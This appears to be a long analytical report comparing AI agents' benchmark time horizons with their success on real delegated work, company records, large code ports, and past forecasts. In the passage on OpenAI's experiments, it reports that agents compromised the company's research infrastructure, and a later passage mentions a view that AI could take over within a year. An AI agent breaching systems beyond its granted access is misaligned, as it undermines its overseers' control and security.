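The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients have already paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI launched it in October 2025 with 240 freelance projects in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. Human graders compared the agent's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. At launch, the best agent, Manus,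 met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

METR's curve implies a success rate much higher than 2.5%. At that time, GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and an agent with that horizon and an average slope should succeed on about 20% of tasks lasting 11.5 hours. A 2.5% success rate corresponds to a horizon of about 10 minutes, which is 3.8 doublings shorter than GPT-5's.

This comparison mixes several causes of the gap. Much of the work was visual, and agents were weak with images and screens even when a computer did the grading. A client also receives a whole set of files, and one that won't open can spoil the rest. The launch scores are a useful measure of the gap in 2025, but the agents tested are more than a year out of date.

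### A constant gap or a widening one

All these comparisons find a gap between passing a test and doing usable work. For a forecaster, it matters whether this gap stays the same size. Suppose agents' horizon on usable work is now g doublings shorter than their benchmark horizon. If both double in the same time D, usable work always lags by g · D, whatever the target. But if the horizon on usable work has a longer doubling time, D′, and the benchmark horizon is n doublings away from the target, then:

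delay = (n + g) · D′ − n · D

The delay now grows with n, so distant targets slip much further than near ones.

METR's maintainer study allows a rough estimate of how much longer the doubling time is when people grade the work. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic ones. If the automatic score rises from 50% to 70% in a year while the maintainers' score rises from 26% to about 36%, the second rise is only 58% as large in log-odds. A doubling time of 131 days on the benchmark then becomes about 227 days for mergeable code. The table applies these figures to METR's 40-hour horizon of November 2026, with g = 1.7.

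| Target | Benchmark horizon | Usable work, constant gap | Usable work, widening gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | August 2027 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | November 2028 | Summer 2029 | Mid-2031 |

If the gap stays constant, both dates move by seven or eight months. If it widens, the date for the month-long target moves by about a year and a half, and the date for the year-long target moves by more than two and a half years. These dates are illustrations, since nobody has shown that the results for these patches apply to projects lasting weeks.

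METR considers the slower rise a statistically weaker finding than the 24-point gap, as The Decoder notes, and it rests on only five models, all from before March 2026. The slower rise could also occur without passing patches getting worse. If maintainers always accepted half of the patches that pass, their score would rise half as fast as the automatic one. If the automatic score rose 20 points a year, the difference would be 10 points a year, very close to what METR found.

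The delay between agents passing tests and producing work that people accept will stay constant only if the share of passing patches that people accept rises as agents improve. If maintainers kept rejecting half of all passing patches, an agent that passed every test would still produce acceptable work only half the time, so it would have no 80% horizon for mergeable code, however long its benchmark horizon became.

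The similar trend on tidy and messy tasks in 2025 is still the best evidence for a constant gap. It covers several years of models, but only a narrow range of messiness, and all the tasks were scored automatically. The developer trials and the better rating for Claude Opus 5.5 also suggest that agents are improving at ordinary work, but they don't establish whether that improvement is as fast as on automatically scored tasks.

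Epoch AI found acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much. The company data that Naam analysed also suggest this. Faisal estimates that that gap has grown roughly threefold since June, although the estimate depends on converting general benchmark scores into horizons.

The data weakly suggest that the gap is widening. The evidence for a constant gap comes mostly from tasks that a computer could grade and from before the latest acceleration, while more recent and realistic comparisons point to slower progress on usable work. A forecaster should therefore use a longer doubling time for usable work, with a wide range around it, instead of adding a fixed delay. Nothing in these studies suggests that progress on usable work has stopped. If maintainers graded patches from late-2026 models in the same way, the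 results would show whether the share they accept has risen.

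## Records of agents at work in companies

Companies that use agents every day have records of the tasks their staff chose to delegate, including vague requests and some that nobody could have fulfilled. In most studies so far, researchers chose the tasks instead. The delegated tasks are closer than any benchmark to the work forecasters want to predict, but they are harder to interpret, because nobody times a person on the same tasks and because staff change what they delegate as agents improve.

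### OpenAI's delegated research tasks

The most detailed records come from OpenAI, which has published two reports on how its research staff use coding agents. Both are titled *Research acceleration*. The first, subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", appeared in September 2026, and the second, subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed on 18 November.

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task succeeded. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed, using estimates instead of timed attempts, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

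The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so these figures and the ones from September can't be treated as a single series. If the new method still leaves out uncertain outcomes, the success rates may be too high, because using an agent's code is clear evidence of success, but a researcher who gives up on the agent may leave no evidence of failure.

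The standard is strict about clarifying questions. If an agent asks which of two datasets to use and the researcher answers, the task presumably no longer counts as a success, though a good employee might have asked the same question. METR's tasks come with full instructions, so an agent seldom needs to ask.

### What researchers choose to delegate

Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. This gap is 2.4 in log-odds, which corresponds to a 16-fold difference in task length on METR's average success curve. Some of the gap may come from length, if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter.

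With differences this wide, the overall success rate can rise even if agents don't improve. Monitoring was among the uses that grew most at OpenAI between January and August. Suppose monitoring's share rose from a fifth of all tasks to two fifths, and agents succeeded on 25% of everything else. The overall rate would rise from 36% to 47% with the same agents. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures don't isolate changes in ability.

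A change in the mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole rise in the success rate from 25% to 46%. If monitoring and serving code were the only two kinds of task, monitoring would have to grow from none of the tasks to about two fifths of them to account for the rise.

People may also delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which would lower the success rate. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Since the start of 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold. This overstates the change in the typical request, because people who make more requests are more likely to include a long one. But OpenAI also found that its own researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

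In the extreme case, people would keep raising the difficulty until agents failed half the time, and the success rate would stay at 50% however fast the agents improved. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a three-hour task in October may be harder than a three-hour task in March. OpenAI could measure the improvement directly by giving its newest agents a sample of the tasks from March. For now, the two kinds of selection have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

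### The automated research intern

In September, OpenAI also said it had met its goal, announced the previous autumn, of having an automated research intern by that month. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

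This is a much weaker claim than saying that agents have a time horizon of a few days, because the definition sets no success rate and allows for human direction. Extending the October success rates to a task of 24 hours, or three working days, gives an agent about a 17% chance of finishing it without help. An agent can therefore meet OpenAI's definition of an intern even if it fails most tasks of that length when left alone.

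Researchers use agents heavily, which suggests they find them valuable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, up from 3.1 in mid-August. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. Running time is weak evidence of the quality of the work, because an agent that repeats a failed action all night also adds to the total.

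At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day. An engineer's eight-hour day costs $1,152 at METR's figure of $144 an hour. An outside company paying list prices for the agents would therefore need each researcher's agents to do about two engineers' work to break even, though OpenAI's own costs may be far lower. In a survey of 101 people that posed a hypothetical choice, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. This suggests that users value the agents highly, but a researcher may value an agent for fast help with small jobs and never trust it with a three-day project.

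OpenAI's staff were less impressed by agents' judgment. In interviews they complained about "AI slop". OpenAI sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and staff credited these to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI still called humans "central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...*).

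It is unclear how much this activity speeds up research. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July and code per person had also grown steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, because OpenAI's models are not far behind and should have had a similar effect.

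The argument is somewhat persuasive, but experiments also need computing power, which agents can't supply by writing code faster. Security measures also hindered OpenAI's experiments. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. A flat number of experiments may therefore reflect limited computing power and security measures more than weak agents.

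### Records from Google and Anthropic

In its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found that some parts of its AI research were becoming automated but that people remained involved. Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is compatible with AI writing most of Google's production code, because an agent can write every line of a change while an engineer tells it what to do.

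The remaining 12% of changes can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which covers only tasks of two to four hours that somebody handed to an agent. Google's figure covers code changes in general, presumably including many that nobody tried to delegate fully, and a one-line correction counts as much as a new feature.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a human and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The share can rise because Claude gets better or because staff let it try more, and the figure doesn't separate the two. It shows a very fast change in how the company works but doesn't give a success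 rate at any task length.

### Naam's ratios

Naam used the records from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts from benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. The ratios of 33 and 41 are the smallest Naam gives, and the largest is 177. The ratios differ because Naam compares the companies' internal horizons with three different measures, all at 80% success.

One yardstick is a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the other ratios use the same internal horizons, the yardsticks compare as follows:

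| Yardstick | 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI | Ratio to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own models, converted from the ECI | 6 to 7 hours | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 17 to 22 hours | 111 | 114 |
| Best model on 1 September, converted from the ECI | 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |
| METR's November measurement | About 8 hours | 40 | 53 |

The last row is an addition to Naam's figures. It is METR's 50% horizon of about 40 hours divided by five, the usual ratio between the two horizons.

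The AI 2027 ratios are evidence against a scenario that assumed accelerating growth, but they don't show that horizons measured on benchmarks are wrong.

The ratios of 133 and 177 are based on a horizon that looks too long. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would normally go with a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, over three times what METR measured in November. The ratios of 33 and 41 are much more credible, because their converted horizons are slightly shorter than METR's. This check is rough because METR's new tasks differ from those used for the conversion, but a 30- to 50-fold gap at 80% success seems real.

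### Replies to Naam

Naam lists three objections: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the requests may be impossible. The comparison with METR's own measurement largely resolves the first, at least for the smaller ratios.

If an Anthropic model was the best on 1 September, that would help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, because they would compare that model's horizon with the work of weaker models at OpenAI and Google. By Naam's figures, the best model's horizon was about four times as long as those of the two companies' own models. An Anthropic lead wouldn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with the work those same models did. Anthropic hasn't published success rates by task length, which Naam criticises, so outsiders can't check whether its staff see a smaller gap.

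The objection about impossible requests is stronger. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist, or to use data it has no permission to open. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but a company's records include everything people ask for. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With METR's average slope, the 80% horizon falls to a fifth of its length, and the 50% horizon to two-thirds. If 20% of requests are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon.

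Mistakes by the classifier have a similar effect. If it misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures, the errors cancel for an agent that succeeds half the time, but an agent with a measured success rate of 80% actually succeeds 87.5% of the time. The measured 80% horizon is therefore only about half as long as the true one.

The gap may also arise because METR and OpenAI define human time differently. METR times newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates may describe its own researchers, who know the company's systems. If those researchers are 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers, as the maintainers were in METR's small comparison, a 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2- and 7-fold. But OpenAI's published method doesn't specify whose time it estimates.

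Together, these differences could explain most of the gap even if METR did not overestimate its agents on its own tasks. But Naam's practical point still holds. Anyone who wants to know when agents will reliably do whatever an employee asks needs a figure that includes impossible requests and is based on the employees' own speed. For that purpose, the horizons measured inside companies are more useful than METR's.

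### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's success rates for March and October show how this can happen. Two points are enough to define a logistic curve, so each month's success rates in the two task-length bands give one curve, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
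| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's, which doubled every 3.6 to 4.3 months. At these rates, the gap between the two would have grown by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5 over the seven months. OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly changed. It grew less than the 50% horizon because the success rate rose more, in log-odds, on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which made the curve of success rate against task length shallower.

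The 80% row is not very reliable, because both 80% horizons are far below two hours, outside the range of the data behind them. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, so a worse result would have more than doubled the growth since March. The same change would have moved the 50% horizon by less than ten minutes.

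OpenAI has results for other task lengths, and Naam's 80% horizons may be based on better data than this two-point curve. But an 80% horizon is sensitive to everything that keeps agents from near-perfect scores, such as impossible requests and classifier errors. If those stay constant, the 80% horizon will grow slowly even when agents get much better at other tasks.

The effect on forecasts is large. On the 50% row, OpenAI's agents reach tasks of a working month in spring 2029, which agrees with the slower forecast from METR's study of maintainers, although both calculations are rough. On the 80% row, they reach such tasks in 2041, but replacing 35% with 32% brings that date forward to early 2031. These records are therefore evidence that progress on delegated work is real and perhaps a little slower than on benchmarks, but forecasters shouldn't use the 80% horizon to predict a date.

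### Large projects that agents have finished

While agents at OpenAI were failing more than half of the tasks that take people an afternoon, engineers elsewhere used agents to finish some very large projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig code, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude.

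GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Engineer's Codex (2026) reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that one engineer led most of the work, with a team's support, and that the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

If that team had five people and needed a year and a half, the rebuild would have taken about 15,000 hours of work. At $144 an hour, that work would have cost $2.2 million. The AI bill was about 6% of that, not counting the pay of the people involved. The 15,000 hours are also 375 times METR's 40-hour time horizon. If they were treated as a time horizon, agents would be about three years ahead of METR's trend.

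But both projects differed from one long task done by an unaided agent. The agents had an existing program to copy, which settled most questions about what the new code should do. They also had tests, so they could find and retry the parts that failed. An engineer supervised throughout and could correct a wrong approach before the agents had built much on it. Agents can also port many parts of a program separately, so the work is more like many shorter tasks with a check after each.

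These conditions are close to ideal for agents, which explains how the same generation of models can port half a million lines of code but fail three quarters of OpenAI's tasks in serving code. The conditions also fit Redwood Research's estimate that agents have much longer horizons on software tasks that are easy to check. However, that estimate is for agents working alone, and nobody has published how often the engineers stepped in during this work.

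We can't calculate a success rate from the two projects because nobody knows how many similar ones failed. An engineer who ports a famous program in 11 days is more likely to write about it than one who gives up after a month. If 20 companies each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 88%. The engineers could also keep correcting the agents until the program worked, so success partly reflects the engineers' skill and patience.

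The ports are still encouraging evidence that a rewrite is worth trying for a company with an old program and thorough tests. To estimate the chance of success, the company would need a list of similar projects, recorded as they began and including those later abandoned.

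## Past forecasts checked against results

Since early 2025, forecasters have published several predictions about AI agents that give a number and a date, which commits them to a specific claim before the result is known. Enough of those dates have now passed to compare the forecasting methods.

Two sets of forecasts concern benchmark scores. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked its readers to predict five benchmark scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of the 421 participants with the results. Both sets cover SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (a collection of hacking-contest problems) and RE-Bench, where 0 is the score of the code an agent starts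 from and 1 is the level human experts reached.

The other forecasts mostly concern METR's time horizon. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment written for governments, projected that agents would complete hours-long software projects 80% of the time in 2027 or 2028 if the trend held. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will start building software instead of buying it, extended the trend in October.

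For November 2026 the table uses METR's working week of 40 hours, as reported by Faisal, and a fifth of that at 80% success.

| Forecast | Made | Method | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, reported by Epoch AI | Around the start of 2025 | Median of 421 people's answers | End of 2025: SWE-bench Verified 88%, Cybench 62%, RE-Bench 1.1 | 80.9%, 82%, 1.13 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | Release dates converted to user ratings, then to scores | January 2026: SWE-bench Verified 87%, Cybench 66%, RE-Bench 0.73 | 80.9%, 82%, 1.13 at the end of 2025 |
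| AI 2027 and its timelines model | April 2025 | Scenario with accelerating growth | SWE-bench Verified 85% by mid-2025; 80% horizon of about 120 hours by the end of 2026 | 74.5%; about 8 hours in November 2026 |
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | Judgment between the recent and long-run pace | 50% horizon of two working weeks around the start of 2028 | One working week by November 2026, ahead of this path |
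| Cotra | January 2026 | Long-run pace, adjusted upwards | 24 hours by the end of 2026 (15 to 40) | About 40 hours in November |
| International AI Safety Report | Early 2026 | Trend extended | Hours-long projects at 80% success in 2027–2028 | 3.1 hours by April 2026, about 8 in November |
| Cotra | March 2026 | Judgment after one strong new model | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |
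| Malo and colleagues | October 2026 | Pace since 2023 extended | One working week around December 2026 | One working week, reported in November |

### Too much weight on the long-run pace

Forecasters who assumed the pace since 2019 would continue underestimated agents' progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. At METR's doubling time of seven months, the best agents would have reached about 8 hours by November 2026, but they reached about 40.

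Greenblatt found that task length doubled about every 135 days in 2025, but thought that a one-time jump with OpenAI's o3 might explain that pace and that growth since then had been closer to the historical average. Greenblatt therefore forecast a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes, that gives 15.5 hours by November 2026, and METR's result was 2.6 times as long.

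About half of this miss, counted in doublings, comes from a change in the measurement. When METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, GPT-5's measured horizon rose to 214 minutes, and doubling every 170 days from there gives 24 hours. The rest comes from underestimating the pace of growth. Going from 214 minutes to 40 hours works out to one doubling every 135 days, the pace Greenblatt had measured and then discounted.

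Earlier in 2025, Greenblatt had thought that much faster progress was plausible, including perhaps a score of 75% to 80% on Cybench by August. When progress fell short of that, Greenblatt lowered the forecast too much. The best Cybench score reached 82% by the end of the year.

Greenblatt also lowered the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, mainly because agents seemed unlikely to do month-long tasks at 80% success by the start of 2028. To reach that milestone, the 80% horizon would have had to double every 96 days on average. Progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected, but the milestone still seems unlikely. The 80% horizon was 8 hours in November 2026, so it would have to double 4.4 times in a little over 13 months, or once every 93 days.

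The dates in the International AI Safety Report also fit the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured at the start of 2026, had an 80% horizon of roughly an hour, if the usual ratio holds. At that pace, the horizon would reach four hours around the beginning of 2027 and eight hours in the second half of the year. But Malo and colleagues give an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for a model released in April 2026. People may disagree about whether that already counts as an hours-long project, but agents had probably met any reasonable definition by November.

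### A backtest of the trend

Malo and colleagues tested the method more systematically. They fitted a trend line only to leading models released in 2023 and 2024, extended it, and compared its predictions with the horizons of the eight leading models that METR measured afterwards. All eight had longer horizons than the trend line predicted. The median ratio of measured to predicted horizon was 3.6, or 1.85 doublings, which is about eight months of progress at their current estimate of 129 days per doubling.

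The eight misses in the same direction are close to a single observation, because one rise in the pace around the end of 2024 would put every later model above the old line. Malo and colleagues add that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result. They also made the comparison after the results were known, so it shows how a simple method would have performed, not how well anyone forecast at the time.

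The same study projects that, if the pace since 2023 continues, agents will reach a 50% horizon of one working week around December 2026 and one working month around September 2027, with an interval for the month of April 2027 to February 2028. At the slower pace since 2019, they would reach these horizons in November 2027 and November 2028. At 80% success, the study projects a horizon of one working month between September 2028 and August 2030, and one working year between January 2030 and August 2032, depending on which pace continues.

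The study's text gives no date for when the trend reaches a working day, or a working year at 50% success, but both can be calculated from its doubling time. Counting back from December 2026 puts the trend line at eight hours in about February 2026, the month Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Counting forwards puts it at 2,000 hours around the end of 2028.

METR's November report roughly confirmed the forecast date for tasks that take a working week. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so judged by release date, the faster trend line's date was about three months too late and the slower line's was more than a year too late. This is only a mild success for the faster line, because a forecast made in October for December had little time to go wrong.

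### Too much weight on one measurement

Cotra, who made the two forecasts of 2026, has a good record, having come third among the 421 participants in the AI Digest survey. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. METR's figure of 40 hours is at Cotra's 80th percentile, and if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would be a little over 50 hours by 31 December. Outcomes above the 80th percentile should happen one time in five, so the forecast was low but not bad.

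Seven weeks later, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours. Unless METR measures an extraordinarily long horizon in December, that guess will be about twice the actual figure.

The new guess assumed a reasonable pace but started from a weak estimate. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours in February becomes 96 hours by the end of December. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the 12-hour estimate: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Barry corrected for errors in task lengths and got 7.6 hours, which would grow to 61 hours at the same pace. The November figure suggests that 12 hours was too high but doesn't prove it, because it comes from a different task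 suite.

Cotra was right to raise the forecast but raised it too far. The geometric mean of the two forecasts is 49 hours, very close to the task length agents would reach by the end of the year at the present pace.

### Benchmark scores

Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on models' Chatbot Arena ratings instead of task length. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The ratings had risen in a nearly straight line over time. The researchers extended that line to January 2026 and used an S-shaped curve to convert the projected rating into a benchmark score. In tests on older data, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. A score combining several benchmarks predicted slightly better than the ratings but was available for fewer models. In some of these tests,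 the forecasts reached only two months ahead.

Forecasts made almost a year ahead were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, the forecast was 0.73 and the best agent scored 1.13. Pimpale and colleagues had expected agents to match the human experts' score around December 2026, but they did so about a year earlier. The 95% interval included the correct date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for planning.

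The paper itself identified the most likely cause of the error. Almost all its data came from models that had improved mainly through larger initial training, and it warned that OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, might make progress faster than predicted. The RE-Bench comparison is also a little unfair to the paper, because it had scores only from agents that METR had put little effort into tuning, and the 1.13 figure covers five of the benchmark's seven problems.

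These forecasts depend heavily on how well the agent's scaffold is tuned. In Pimpale and colleagues' own simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the same model solved 62.2% in the best public scaffold. They therefore forecast that well-tuned agents would reach 90% in March 2026 and simple ones in January 2028. If a forecaster doesn't specify the scaffold, the predicted date could vary by almost two years.

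The AI Digest survey did better on RE-Bench, where its median of 1.1 was almost exact. On the other two benchmarks, the survey and the statistical method had nearly the same errors. Epoch AI read the reasons some participants gave for their Cybench forecasts. Many had not extended the existing trend and just thought the benchmark looked hard. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The survey's median was also too low on OSWorld (60% against a result of 72.6%), but it was almost exact on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%).

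Everyone's forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, including AI 2027's, were instead too high. Faulty problems don't seem to explain the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, and the many models it had run solved 87% between them, though no single model scored that high. Epoch AI finds the shortfall slightly puzzling and says it might be chance.

The participants did much worse at forecasting AI's effects outside benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many also assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, so their forecasts would have been too low even with the correct starting figure. They also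 expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

### The grades for AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo, of the AI 2027 team, graded the team's scenario by comparing each quantity's actual growth with its growth in the scenario. A grade of 1 means growth was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. Averaging over categories of prediction gives 0.58 to 0.66. Averaging over all 15 predictions gives 0.75, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower range because they are more uncertain about what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be.

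OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors estimate the real lead at two months or less. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule but admit that some were easy. One described how companies train models to follow a written specification, which was already true when they published it.

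The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central path from the April 2025 timelines model. The ratio was 0.66 when compared with the path on the team's originally published graph, which contained an error.

Agents have since fallen behind the central path, which reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's November result implies about 8 hours. Agents could be on schedule in early 2026 and nearly four doublings behind by November because a curve with shrinking doubling times looks much like an ordinary exponential at first. Their progress in 2025 was therefore weak evidence that growth would accelerate as the model assumed.

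In August 2026, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. The calculation no longer included some older predictions, such as the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out the SWE-bench miss. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. If both comparisons are right, the scenario greatly overestimated time horizons and underestimated how much AI with short horizons could speed up research.

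### How much these results can prove

All these outcomes come from about two years in which growth was faster than before. In such a period, forecasts based on the recent pace will be more accurate than those based on the long-run pace, and forecasts of little growth will do badly. The reverse would be true in a slowdown. The 2018 estimate that training computing power doubled every 3.4 months also relied on recent data, and it was much too fast. The record is a good reason to prefer the pace since 2023 when forecasting the next year, but it doesn't show when that pace will end.

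The forecasts also largely depend on a single source. Greenblatt, Cotra, the AI 2027 team and Malo and colleagues all worked from METR's time horizons, and METR also supplied the results. If METR's task suites misrepresent how hard week-long tasks are, the forecasts and the results contain the same error, and a forecast can look accurate when both are wrong.

Almost all of the scores also come from benchmarks. None of the forecasts in the table were about what share of a real job agents would take over by a given date. In October, agents at OpenAI finished about a third of the delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Even a perfect forecast of METR's horizon would not have predicted that result. The survey's revenue question comes closest to practical use, and participants were off by nearly a factor of two. Revenue can also grow because people pay for help with work they still do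 themselves.

### The present spread of forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will do most human work have been less stable than the measurements behind them. According to Sarma and colleagues, a large survey of AI researchers predicted that machines would be better than people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than a survey from the previous year had predicted. The predicted date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put artificial general intelligence in the 2030s.

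Smaller teams have revised their forecasts as quickly. The AI Futures Project reported in April 2026 that Lifland's median for an Automated Coder had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 because agents had improved at programming faster than expected. By November, Lifland and the other forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher, a stronger milestone, in 2027. A median that moves by more than four years within one year was not a precise estimate, whichever version turns out to be right.

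METR's findings at Anthropic persuaded others too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and calls for a pause in development. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes many sceptics.

Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, is among the forecasters with later dates. On a November episode of Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His forecasts differ greatly, but not completely, from the AI Futures Project's, and some of the difference arises because full automation covers far more work than AI research.

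Better benchmark forecasts would probably not resolve the disagreement over when AI will surpass human workers at every task. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected this by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Erdil differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards such AI. Two people can agree on when agents will reach a one-month time horizon and still disagree by a decade about when an agent will replace an employee.

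The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can be checked soon. It will have been wrong if 2027 ends without one and nobody has deliberately slowed development. Erdil's median forecast will take much longer to check.
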